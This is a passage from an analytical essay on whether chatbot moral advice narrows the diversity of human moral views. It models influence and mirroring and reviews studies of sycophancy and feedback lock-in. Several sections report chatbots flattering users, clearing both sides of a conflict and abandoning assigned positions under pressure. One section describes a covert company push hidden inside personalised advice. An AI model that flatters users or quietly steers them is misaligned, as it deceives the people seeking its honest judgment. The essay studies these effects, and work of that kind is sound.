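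When the influence weight w is 0.3, random answers add only 0.09 to the variance that a single answer leaves, because the formula squares w. With a weight of 0.13, as in the first study by Landes and colleagues, a single answer leaves 0.76 of the variance and random answers leave 0.77. To preserve all of the variance when w is 0.3, random answers would need a standard deviation of about 2.4, more than twice that of the views of the people asking.

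Diversity can therefore shrink even when an AI's answers cover the same range as the population's views. In the second row of the table, the ranges match and 42% of the variance is still lost. Russo and colleagues' method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, brings the overall mix of answers closer to the mix of human judgements, but it doesn't match each answer to a person who would have agreed with it. Someone at either end of the line will usually hear an answer that is further toward the other end than their own view.

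In the second row, 0.09 of the remaining variance of 0.58, or about 16%, comes from which answer people happened to receive. Differences in wording can have the same effect. A survey would record the resulting disagreement as moral diversity, even though people's only reason for disagreeing is what the chatbot told them.

Yes-or-no questions work differently, because nobody can move 30% of the way from "yes" to "no". Suppose that half of all users think the father should move, that the chatbot recommends the move to a random half of those who ask, and that 30% of users adopt whatever it recommends. The population remains evenly divided, so the spread of views is fully preserved. But half of those who followed the advice have changed sides, so 15% of all users have reversed their verdict by chance. How much diversity random answers protect therefore depends on whether people compromise with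 advice or adopt it outright, though in both cases chance replaces some of the convictions people had.

### Rival systems

How much variety competition between AI companies preserves depends on how users come to use one system or another. In the table, two rival systems give opposite answers, +1 and −1. If users get one at random, the result is the same as for random answers. If each user picks the system nearer to their own view, and views follow a bell curve, 0.92 of the variance survives.

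That figure doesn't show how the distribution of views has changed. Before anyone asked the AI, about 24% of users were undecided, with views between −0.3 and 0.3. Afterwards nobody is in that range, since even a user who began at 0.01 has moved to 0.31. Users within each camp agree more, with the variance falling by half, from 0.36 to 0.18, as it would if everyone got the same answer. The two camps also move further apart, as the average distance of each from the centre grows from 0.80 to 0.86.

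Real chatbots do not yet offer much choice of moral views, since the models that Russo and colleagues tested often leaned the same way. Most people also probably use the chatbot that came with their phone or that their employer pays for, which is closer to random assignment than to choosing the chatbot whose views are nearest their own.

This could change if developers offered advisers with declared moral outlooks. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) suggest that a Catholic expert might program one version of a moral adviser and a utilitarian philosopher another, and that users could choose between them. The Catholic version would be for people who want to be good Catholics but do not know which principles apply to their situation. It would help them act on their faith, but Catholic families now interpret their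 duties to an ageing father in many ways, and the adviser would tend to replace these with one expert's interpretation.

### Mirroring and its opposite

Perfect mirroring preserves all the variance in moral views because the chatbot's answer, a, equals the user's existing view, x, so nobody's view changes. A daughter who was leaning towards the care home before the conversation is still leaning towards it afterwards. She may have found the conversation comforting, but it has given her no advice.

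Real mirroring is usually incomplete. Suppose that a chatbot starts from a standard answer c and moves a fraction m of the way towards the user's view before replying:

a = mx + (1 − m)c

Substituting this into the averaging model gives the same result as a single answer with an influence weight of w(1 − m), so mirroring preserves diversity only to the extent that it reduces the advice's influence. If a chatbot's answers move halfway toward each user's view, its effective weight is 0.15 instead of 0.3, and 0.72 of the variance remains instead of 0.49.

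A chatbot could also exaggerate users' views when it agrees with them. If it exaggerates every view by a fifth, so that a user at 1 gets an answer at 1.2, the variance rises to 1.12. People then disagree more than before, although nobody has heard a new argument.

By contrast, a chatbot that always argued for the opposite view would homogenise opinions the most, though the challenge may be good for users' thinking. If a user at 1 hears an answer at −1 and a user at −1 hears an answer at 1, both move towards the centre, and only 16% of the variance remains.

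Mirroring also preserves the diversity of reasons less well than the diversity of verdicts. If a brother and sister disagree about moving their father, a chatbot could approve of both views, telling the brother that moving protects their father's well-being and the sister that staying at home respects his autonomy. If the brother had been thinking about money and the sister about a promise to their mother, they would still disagree, but now in the same terms as thousands of other families.

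### Where the averaging model goes wrong

In the averaging model, everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards an answer. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues, in which users of the same chatbot became no more alike, suggests that this is wrong. One explanation is that some people are much easier to influence than others. If half of all users move 60% of the way and the other half do not move, the average weight is still 0.3, and an answer at 0 leaves 0.58 of the variance. But an answer at 3, far from what most people think, raises the variance to 1.39, because half the population moves a long way and the other half does not move. Unpopular advice may therefore divide people even when everyone gets the same answer.

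The figures also describe only one exchange. If users return with the same question and nothing else influences them, the single answer leaves 0.24 of the variance after two exchanges and less than 0.03 after five. With a new random answer each time, the variance settles at about 0.18, and eventually all of it is due to chance. If users keep choosing the nearer of the two rival systems, they all end up very close to +1 or −1, and the variance returns to 1.00. Measuring only the variance would therefore miss the change from a continuous range of opinion to two opinions.

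Finally, the users in the averaging model never speak to one another. *AI Moral Enhancement* criticizes philosophers' proposals for AI moral advisers on similar grounds, the most extreme of which imagine the AI as a self-contained oracle. It argues that the moral improvement we know of comes from people connected by information technology who discuss moral questions with each other. A brother who never uses a chatbot may still hear the chatbot's argument from his sister, or he may talk her out of it. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people's ideas became more alike as they borrowed from one another without any AI, so a population that never consulted a chatbot would not necessarily keep all its original variance.

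### How much do chatbots mirror their users?

Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, made an early attempt to measure mirroring. They adapted 333 opinionated tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism and sent them to five language models, including the one then behind ChatGPT. On average the replies agreed with the user 3.02 times as often as they disagreed, with a range of 1.63 to 6.22.

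Some of this agreement would have occurred without mirroring. Of the 333 statements, 199 supported the cause in question and 134 opposed it. A chatbot that favoured all four causes, whoever it was talking to, would therefore have agreed about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed. The lowest of the five ratios is barely above 1.5, though the average is well above it.

A better test gives the same chatbot both sides of the same quarrel. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 conflicts from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues also used. In each original post, commenters had cleared the narrator. A second version told the story from the point of view of the other person, who was at fault. The chatbot had to say only whether the narrator was to blame. Klem and Peters counted it as moral sycophancy when the chatbot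 cleared both narrators, because it had told each opponent that they were in the right.

Researchers tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both on their public websites and through an API, the direct connection that developers use to build a model into their own software. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but in 43.0% on its website. ChatGPT cleared both sides more often on its website than through the API, by 24.2 percentage points.

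Klem and Peters also measured three milder behaviours in replies to users whom commenters had judged at fault: validating the user, softening criticism, and accepting the user's description of events. The combined rate for all four measures was higher on the website than through the API for ChatGPT (82% against 64%), Claude (64% against 45%) and Gemini (57% against 47%), but lower for DeepSeek. Published figures may therefore understate how much mirroring the public encounters, because researchers rarely test the websites. In a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had mainly used APIs.

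The study suggests that DeepSeek's website may be more consistent because Chinese culture puts more weight on social harmony. That explanation seems weak because the same company's model cleared both sides almost twice as often through the API as on the website. Hidden instructions or other features of the website could also explain the difference, and the study was not designed to identify the cause.

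They also repeated each question three times on the websites, in separate conversations. For 91.4% of conflicts, the chatbot cleared both sides either all three times or never. So most of the variation in these moral verdicts comes from who is telling the story and how, rather than from chance.

However, a model that tells users they did nothing wrong is not always mirroring their views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that models told users they were not at fault in 51% of cases where commenters had seen a clear transgression. Some people who write such posts are defending themselves, but others already suspect that they did wrong. Many of the East Asian carers described earlier considered a nursing home unfilial, and a carer who has chosen one may feel guilty. If a chatbot tells her that she did nothing wrong, it is disagreeing with her.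 If it gives every guilty carer the same reassurance, their views of what children owe their parents could converge.

Other measurements suggest that chatbots usually mirror users only partly. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared independent assessments of an action or opinion by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with their replies to a user who presented it as their own. When replying to users, the models were more agreeable or more non-committal, and they tended to find some merit in unpopular opinions instead of opposing them outright. In the averaging model, this corresponds to m between 0 and 1, except when the chatbot takes no position and so gives the user nothing to move towards.

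The value of m may also depend on the user's tone. *SyPS* (2026) argues that tests with a single neutral request can underestimate mirroring, because real users express confidence, distress or a wish for approval. A son who writes that he can no longer cope may get a more accommodating answer than a researcher who calmly describes the same situation.

Training on people's preferences may not be the main cause of mirroring, although it is often blamed because people like to hear that they are right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked SmolLM3, a small open model, through its training and measured how often it validated users whom Reddit commenters had judged at fault. The rate was 4.7% before the model learned to imitate example replies, 62.0% afterwards, and 52.1% after preference training. Most of the increase came from the examples, and preference training slightly reduced it.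 Results from one small model may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, but they show that changing the people who rate replies would not necessarily remove mirroring.

### When both sides can move

These tests measure what chatbots say but not how it affects the people who read it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured both. They assigned each of 266 people in the United States one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. One group read a statement opposing their view and had time to reflect. A second group debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, instructed to take the opposite side. A third group debated with a version that was also given their age, occupation, general opinions and initial argument.

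The chatbot's position changed more than the participants' views did. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved by an average of 1.19 points in the second group, and the gap between chatbot and participant shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71. The participants' views changed by 0.87 points, compared with 0.75 for people who had only read a statement, a difference that was not statistically significant. For 44 of the 84 people who debated with the standard chatbot, the gap narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and for 22 it narrowed mainly because they did.

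The experiment allows a rough check on the influence weight of 0.3. At that weight, people who began 3.46 points away from the chatbot should have moved about 1.04 points towards it. Their actual changes would give a weight of only 0.25 even if all of them were towards the chatbot, and the true weight was probably lower because the figures count changes in either direction. The debate itself added only about 0.04 to whatever effect an opposing statement would have had. People may hold firmer views on public controversies than on a dilemma they have just read, but this result is another reason to think the averaging model's figures are exaggerated.

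The chatbot also moved about a third of the initial distance toward participants' positions. If an ordinary chatbot did the same, an influence weight of 0.3 would fall to 0.2, and a common starting answer would leave 0.64 of the variance instead of 0.49. This is a loose analogy, since the researchers told GPT-4o to oppose each participant rather than defend the same position with everyone.

In the study by Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, personal stories changed the chatbot's position 40% of the time, about as often as emotional appeals (40%) and step-by-step arguments (41%), although the researchers emphasise that stories were particularly likely to do so. A daughter who describes her father's fall and her promise to him seems to have about as good a chance of persuading the chatbot as one who presents a careful argument.

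The chatbot changed its position more when it knew more about the participant. In the third group, it moved by 1.48 points, while participants' views changed by 0.93, not significantly more than those of people who had only read a statement. But the personal details served mainly as material for the debate. Nobody asked the chatbot to work out what followed from the participant's own values, as the philosophers who favour personalised moral advisers propose.

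### Advice from the user's own values

People often fail to live up to their own principles, Giubilini and Savulescu observe. Someone who wants to recycle a cup, for example, may not know what it is made of or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin. Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that would gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits the user's values. It could also rank the other options by how well they fit. To learn the user's values, it could ask what they consider right in various situations, store the answers and infer rules from them.

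Giubilini and Savulescu model the adviser on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, whereas their adviser's verdict is conditional on the user's principles. Two daughters in the same circumstances could therefore receive opposite advice about their fathers, for a reason each accepts.

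An adviser that reasons from a person's values differs from a chatbot that mirrors their verdict, because a person's verdict can conflict with their values. Suppose a daughter plans to move her father by telling him he is going on a short holiday, but she says honesty matters to her more than convenience. A mirroring chatbot would help her plan the story, whereas the adviser would point out that it conflicts with her commitment to honesty.

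The averaging model can represent the difference. Suppose that each user's initial view is the sum of the view their values support, v, and an error, e, that comes from haste or missing facts. Let v account for 0.8 of the original variance and e for 0.2, with no correlation between them. If the adviser always answers v, the new view is v + (1 − w)e, and with w at 0.3 the new variance is

0.8 + 0.49 × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

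In the best case, a personalised adviser removes some diversity, but only diversity that came from mistakes. This assumes that the adviser knows the user's values and that those values imply an answer. Random answers have roughly the opposite effect, since they wear away people's convictions and add accidental differences.

Some parts of the proposal could also push users towards agreement. A panel of moral experts would set basic limits, such as never recommending killing or stealing. The adviser might learn from the choices of other people with similar values, which would make the members of each group more alike. Giubilini and Savulescu also do not aim for a permanent variety of moral codes. They reject moral relativism, describe the personalised version as a first step away from it, and hope the adviser might eventually help users towards more objective moral views, perhaps even by persuading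 them.

### The echo-chamber objection

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that an adviser that takes its principles from the user could become an echo chamber. If it only helps people follow principles they already accept, it can hardly improve those principles, however bad they are. Imposing limits solves part of the problem, but deciding where to set them requires taking a moral position, which the proposal was supposed to leave to users. Galatolo and colleagues also object that the adviser leaves people out of the reasoning because it only tells them which action fits their principles.

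Giubilini and Savulescu anticipated the first part of this objection. They expect the adviser to produce some unwelcome results and regard this as a strength. Someone who asks for advice on strictly utilitarian grounds might hear that he should give most of his income to charity. He could accept this, settle for giving a third, or conclude that he is not a utilitarian after all. Adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit each other in this way leads to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

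The reply works only if the adviser tells the user the unwelcome result and stands by it when the user objects. The evidence on mirroring gives little reason to expect a personalised version of today's chatbots to do that. In the experiment by Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, GPT-4o was told to defend a position, and it retreated further from that position when it had personal information about the user. An adviser that gives way like this would be an echo chamber in practice, even if its designers didn't intend it to be.

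*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) raises a different problem, which is that people do not have a fixed set of values they could enter into a machine. Their priorities vary with the situation, their mood and recent events, and a single experience, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, can change them. A son who ranks his father's freedom above his father's safety in January may reverse the order after his father falls in March, and an adviser still using his January answers would give him advice that no longer fits his values. The paper also notes that users may ignore the advice or look for a second opinion, so the advice could have little influence.

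In response to this kind of concern, *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on a person's writing and other information about them, so that it can infer how their values have changed. The model might then help users understand themselves and decide what kind of person they want to become. But a record of someone's past cannot show how they will respond to a situation they have never faced, such as deciding whether to move a father into care, which most people do only once.

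### Personalised or generalist?

Matthieu Queloz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, questions whether any adviser could calculate the answer from a person's values. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, he discusses whether truths form a consistent and connected whole, so that someone who knows enough of them can work out the rest. Language models could use such a structure to fill gaps in what they have learned. Queloz argues that truths about what people ought to do lack this structure, so people have to do more of their practical thinking themselves.

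Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, prefers generalist advisers, which do not adapt to the individual, although treating deliberation as a personal matter might seem to favour personalised ones. The care-home case suggests one argument for this preference. If a daughter values both her father's freedom and his safety, and no system ranks them, her past choices do not settle what she should do now. She has to decide how much each matters here. A personalised adviser that extrapolated from her record would make this decision for her and present it as her own. A generalist adviser could not present its answer as hers, so she could more easily see that the decision was still hers to make.

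Queloz develops this line of thought in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) but argues that it also limits generalist advisers. If no system determines how to weigh freedom against safety, a generalist adviser cannot derive the correct weighting, and any balance it recommends will be one of several defensible ones.

The exchange between Leuenberger and Queloz is mainly about good deliberation, but it also has consequences for the spread of views. A generalist adviser that gives a verdict is in the first row of the table, which leaves the least variance of the five. It can avoid this by setting out several views without giving a verdict, though its users might still come to rely on the same list of considerations. A personalised adviser would preserve more disagreement, but some of that disagreement might reflect the adviser's guesses about its users.

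In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) defends a form of personalisation he calls co-reasoning, which tries to avoid both problems. The user takes part in the deliberation and makes the decision, while the adviser confronts them with discrepancies between their stated values, the values they aspire to and their behaviour. This is meant to protect users from "value hijacking". It also partly answers Galatolo and colleagues' complaint that the user takes no part in the reasoning.

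In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz gives a political response, arguing that personalised advice can turn an injustice into a private problem of living up to one's ideals. For example, an exhausted daughter might spend an evening examining how she falls short of her idea of a good child, when the real difficulty is that her town has no affordable home help. If every family receives such advice separately, they may keep their different views about filial duty and never discuss the shortage they share. Queloz wants people to be able to publicly challenge the norms behind such advisers, and he thinks some civic burdens should not be personalised at all.

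In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang interprets the criticism as a claim that co-reasoning does not sufficiently protect against manipulation by bad actors. The averaging model shows why such manipulation would be hard to detect. Suppose a company adds the same small push, b, towards care homes to every personalised answer. The average view moves by w × b, but the variance is exactly what it would have been without the push. Users would still disagree with one another as much as before, so a study that measured only moral diversity would miss the manipulation.

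## Could convergence become hard to reverse?

Convergence could sustain itself if new AI models learn from people who took their views from older ones. Mathematical models show that such a loop can entrench a belief, but only under conditions that may not hold in practice. The main study of real conversations found that the subjects people wrote about became less varied after some model updates. It did not measure their opinions, and the change has other possible explanations.

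### How the loop works

The averaging model treated the chatbot's answers as fixed. In practice, developers keep replacing their models, and they train the new ones partly on recent writing and on recent users' preferences. This makes a loop possible:

1. A model learns from what people write and which replies they prefer.
2. People who ask it for advice adopt some of its views.
3. Those people write posts and articles and rate chatbots' replies, so their new views enter the data.
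4. Developers train the next model on that data, in which the adopted views now look more popular than they were.

The second step has some experimental support, including changes that lasted two weeks. But the loop doesn't necessarily reduce diversity. Suppose a population is split 60/40, like the raters in the earlier example, between respecting a father's refusal and putting his safety first. Before each new version of a chatbot is released, one person in ten adopts the answer the current version gives them. If the chatbot's answers are also split 60/40, opinion stays at 60/40, because as many people join each side as leave it.

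The result is different if training exaggerates the majority. At the strong setting described earlier, preference training turns a 60% majority among raters into 98% of the answers. If the raters reflect the whole population, the majority grows to 64% after one version, 76% after five and 86% after ten.

Reversing the trend also becomes harder. At the start, critics need to win over just over 10% of the population to become the majority, and the next model would then favour their side. After ten versions of the model, they need to win over more than 36%. These figures assume that nothing except the chatbot changes anyone's mind, so they only illustrate the mechanism.

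Lock-in is a state in which a society's beliefs or values have become very hard to change. People can converge on a moral view without lock-in, since they may still respond to a good argument and so can still correct a shared mistake.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a feedback loop between people and AI could stop people from responding to new evidence. In its mathematical model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The people also hear the AI's latest estimate, and the AI learns theirs, but the people do not talk to one another.

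Every estimate comes with a precision, which expresses how confident its holder is. Suppose a person's own measurements have precision p and the AI reports precision q. The person discounts the AI's confidence by a factor λ₂ and combines the two:

new precision = p + λ₂q

new estimate = (p × own estimate + λ₂q × AI's estimate) / (p + λ₂q)

The AI's estimate already includes what the person told it earlier, so a person who treats it as independent information counts the same evidence twice. The AI then discounts the person's inflated confidence by a factor λ₁, learns from it, and passes the result on to everyone.

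Each trip around the loop multiplies this borrowed confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If the product is below 1, the repetitions fade and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially and soon overwhelms anything people learn for themselves. With 100 people, the group locks in when both factors are 0.11 (a product of 1.21) but not when both are 0.09 (a product of 0.81).

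People end up agreeing in both cases, but in a locked-in society evidence would hardly change their minds. On a moral question, that evidence might be an experience, such as seeing a father settle happily into a care home that his children had dreaded.

Two limits make the result less alarming. First, it shows that a locked-in group misses the truth, but not by how much. The earliest measurements count most, and in a large group their errors may largely cancel out, so the miss could be small. Second, the threshold seems very easy to cross with a billion users only if every extra user makes the AI more confident. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each member of a large group less weight. If the AI gave all its users a combined weight of 1, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's belief more than their own.

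### A hundred simulated people

The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model played an authority that read all 100 opinions and announced a summary. Each simulated person was then told how far to trust the authority and revised their opinion.

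The simulation covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. Opinions on the Ginsburg question began in two camps, with an average of about 0.5, and gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

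If the simulated people had only averaged their views, they would have ended up near the middle. Something else moved them to one end, perhaps a bias in the model that simulated all of them. They also had no friends to argue with and saw no new evidence. The simulation therefore shows that lock-in can happen among copies of one model under instructions that favour it, but it is weak evidence about real people.

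### What people wrote to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a website offering access to OpenAI's models. They removed conversations that looked automated. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "public health services", and the researchers arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

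They measured variety with what they call lineage diversity. For two concepts picked at random from users' messages, they found the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number on that branch, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

The score ranges from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when no branch smaller than the whole tree contains any two of them. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair has 1,000 concepts.

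But close matches heavily affect the average. If one pair in a thousand were identical concepts and the rest were unrelated, the score would also be about 0.5. A modest increase in messages about one subject, such as an election, could therefore lower the score considerably. Like embeddings, the measure does not distinguish between opposite opinions. A daughter who wants to move her father and a brother who opposes the move would both contribute the concept "elder care".

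Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model. The researchers then examined the dates when the website switched to a new version of either model. They had enough data for three of these updates, and the trend in their main measure turned downwards at each one. Their method tests for a sudden change in the slope of the trend, not an immediate fall, although the paper describes the results as sudden drops. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, four of the five alternative measures showed no significant decline, and one of those four pointed upwards.

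### Could something else explain the change?

Diversity might fall after an update because the update attracts different users, who already write about a narrower range of subjects. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after updates, accounting for factors such as language and the passage of time. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. The main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07) and covered only 181 people. A change in users therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, though the evidence is weak.

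The same people may also have begun to use the models for different tasks. If they took their specialised work to GPT-4 and everything else to GPT-3.5 Turbo, one trend could fall while the other rose without anyone's interests changing. The researchers doubt that this explains the difference for value-laden concepts, but the study cannot rule out that people took different kinds of moral and political questions to the two models. News events that coincided with an update could have had a similar effect.

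Even if the updates narrowed what people wrote, that would not show that the loop exists. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, any of which might affect the next message a user sends. A direct test would compare a model trained on recent users' data with an otherwise identical model trained without it. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they do not yet know why the changes occurred. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots and outside researchers could run with a browser extension that alters the chatbots' replies.

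### The range of facts

Researchers have better measurements of a related risk called knowledge collapse, in which people who rely on AI gradually lose access to much of what humanity knows. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud et al., 2025), a team led by researchers at the University of Copenhagen tested 27 models on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, marriage and the Berlin Wall. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, for example by requesting an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses.

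A language model split the responses into 70 million claims about the world, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims for each topic, with the same entropy formula that gives the effective number of views. As a baseline, they used up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic.

Every model was less diverse than the search results. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while Google averaged 3,110, so GPT-5 was about 15.7% less diverse than Google. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, but 18.7% is how much more diverse Google was than GPT-5. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots want to be your Google replacement* repeated the error. The true gap may still be larger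 than 15.7%, because the sample of search results captured less of the full range of claims than the samples from the models did.

However, few people read 40 pages about a topic, and if most open the first result, they may all read the same page. The study therefore compares what the two sources make available rather than what people learn from them.

Diversity has grown substantially over the past three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, with some of the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. A strong loop would produce the opposite. Letting the models consult web pages also increased their diversity, from an average of about 940 effective claims to about 1,600. But Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written text comes to dominate the web. Digital Trends reports that Isabelle Augenstein, the study's senior author, has the same worry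 about future models that train on such text. It adds that knowledge collapse has not happened yet.

The study counted factual claims, so it provides little evidence about moral views. A chatbot could mention hundreds of different facts about care homes and still give every family the same recommendation.

### What could slow or break the loop

Taking the AI away might not reverse convergence. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people's creative work stayed more alike after they lost access to AI help. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same is true of moral views.

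People who form their views without AI can help resist convergence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which stories lost diversity as AI systems revised one another's work, while groups that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Someone who has cared for her own parents, for example, may know things that no chatbot has told her, but her experience affects the loop only if it reaches other people or the training data.

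Rival AI systems could also help. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different models favour different parts of the range of valid answers, although large parts of that range never appeared in any model's replies. The benefit depends on how separate the rivals are, because ChatGPT and Gemini would be part of the same feedback loop if both learned from a web full of each other's output.

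*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people learn from one another and from an AI that summarises their beliefs. Several local systems, each trained on a particular community or topic, always made people's beliefs more accurate than they were without AI. Replacing these with a single global system made people less accurate about at least one topic. People in the model eventually reach a consensus whether or not they use AI, so the model shows how AI affects the accuracy of that consensus, but not whether disagreement survives.

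The same model suggests that one way developers could weaken the loop is to update their systems more slowly. If an AI follows people's current beliefs too quickly, it keeps feeding its own influence back to them, and almost no choice of training data improves learning across a wide range of societies. With slow enough updates, some choices do improve it.

Developers could also give minority views more weight in training. In the model, this helps when the majority and minority have a fair amount of contact. When the two groups are highly segregated, the loop can exaggerate the minority's views instead, so developers would need to know a lot about the society they serve. In the 60/40 example, developers could stop the majority's growth just by making the chatbot's answers match the existing split.

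Generational change brings in people whose views the loop has not yet shaped. If newcomers in that example replace one person in a hundred between versions, and are evenly divided between the two sides, the majority levels off at about 95% instead of approaching 100%. If they replace one person in ten, it levels off at about 74%. Even replacing one in a hundred per version is fast when new models appear several times a year. The effect also depends on young people forming their views before they start asking chatbots.

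A dispute about knowledge collapse raises the same issue. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, argue that shared knowledge could vanish if good AI advice leads people to stop learning for themselves. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this happens in their model only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and that including them would change its stability results. Older people can pass on what they learned before chatbots existed, for example by telling their grandchildren what it was like to care for a parent.

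### Learning from moral change

A more ambitious response is to train AI systems to expect moral views to change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built tools for this from texts written between 1221 and 2022. They trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on texts from each of nine centuries, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past.

Developers can use these models to test whether a training method follows changing values, predicts later ones or avoids holding back changes in people's values. In the third test, the AI learns from a model of one century's people. The researchers then train that model on the AI's replies and also move it towards the next century's values. The score depends on how closely the values of the model of people resemble those of later centuries.

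The researchers compared methods that keep retraining an AI on current preferences with methods that extend past trends into the future. In the feedback test, the successful runs scored between 36.5 and 39.0, and neither approach was clearly better. The researchers call the results exploratory and acknowledge that the texts have little cultural diversity and that the historical models reflect the values of their times only to a limited extent.

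ProgressGym scores movement towards later values as progress, so it cannot distinguish an improvement from a mistake that later centuries shared. It also cannot show whether a feedback loop reduces moral diversity, because each test uses a single model to represent everyone in a century. The eighteenth-century model, for example, represents both slave traders and abolitionists.

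## Is moral diversity worth preserving?

Moral diversity is valuable on open questions because people who disagree can find one another's mistakes. It is also valuable where several answers are good, because a society that settles on one gives up what the others offer. It matters much less once people have thoroughly tested the answers to a question and agreed on one. How they reach agreement matters too, because if a million people believe something only because the same chatbot told them, their agreement provides no more evidence than the chatbot's answer alone.

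### Dissent as a way of finding mistakes

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of disagreement in *On Liberty* (1859). He starts from the fact that people make mistakes, and so do whole societies. Most people trust the opinions of those who happen to be around them. The causes that make a man an Anglican in London, Mill writes, would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Beijing. Mill thinks human judgement is still fairly reliable because people can correct their errors through experience and discussion. They may rely on an opinion if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has succeeded.

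An unpopular opinion can be useful whether or not it is true. If it is true, people who never hear it remain in error. If it is partly true, which Mill considers the most common case, it supplies something the popular view leaves out. Even a false opinion makes its opponents remember why they reject it. Without opposition, people forget the reasons for their beliefs and eventually much of the meaning. Mill thought this had happened to most Christians of his day, who agreed that the poor are blessed but lived by the customs of their nation or class.

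Mill applied the same reasoning to conduct and called for different "experiments of living". One family might take turns caring for their father, another might pay for help at home, and a third might move him into a care home. Their neighbours can then see how each father gets on. If the same advice leads every family to the same choice, nobody finds out how the alternatives would have worked.

This argument treats diversity as a means of reaching the truth, so it weakens as a question becomes settled. Mill accepted this. He expected more doctrines to become undisputed as humanity improved, and he thought one could almost measure human well-being by the number and importance of such truths. He regretted only that people would no longer have to defend what they believed. He wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, as Socrates had done by questioning people until they saw that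 they did not understand their own opinions. Mill's argument therefore doesn't require anyone to believe the opposing case on a settled question, as long as people understand it.

On open questions, his argument may still require less diversity than one might expect. If 98% of a population holds one view and 1% holds each of two others, the effective number of views is only about 1.1, yet each view has somebody to defend it. A few able dissenters could be enough to expose a mistake if other people listen to them. Experiments of living need more people, because one family's good experience with a care home might be luck.

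Mill has another argument that does not depend on uncertainty. He says that people differ in what helps them to flourish, and that it is harder to fit someone with a life than with a coat. He adds that judgement improves only with use, and that a person who lets others choose their plan of life needs no ability except imitation. The argument supports variety even among people who have nothing left to learn about morality. But it applies mainly to choices that affect the chooser, and a move to a care home affects the father most.

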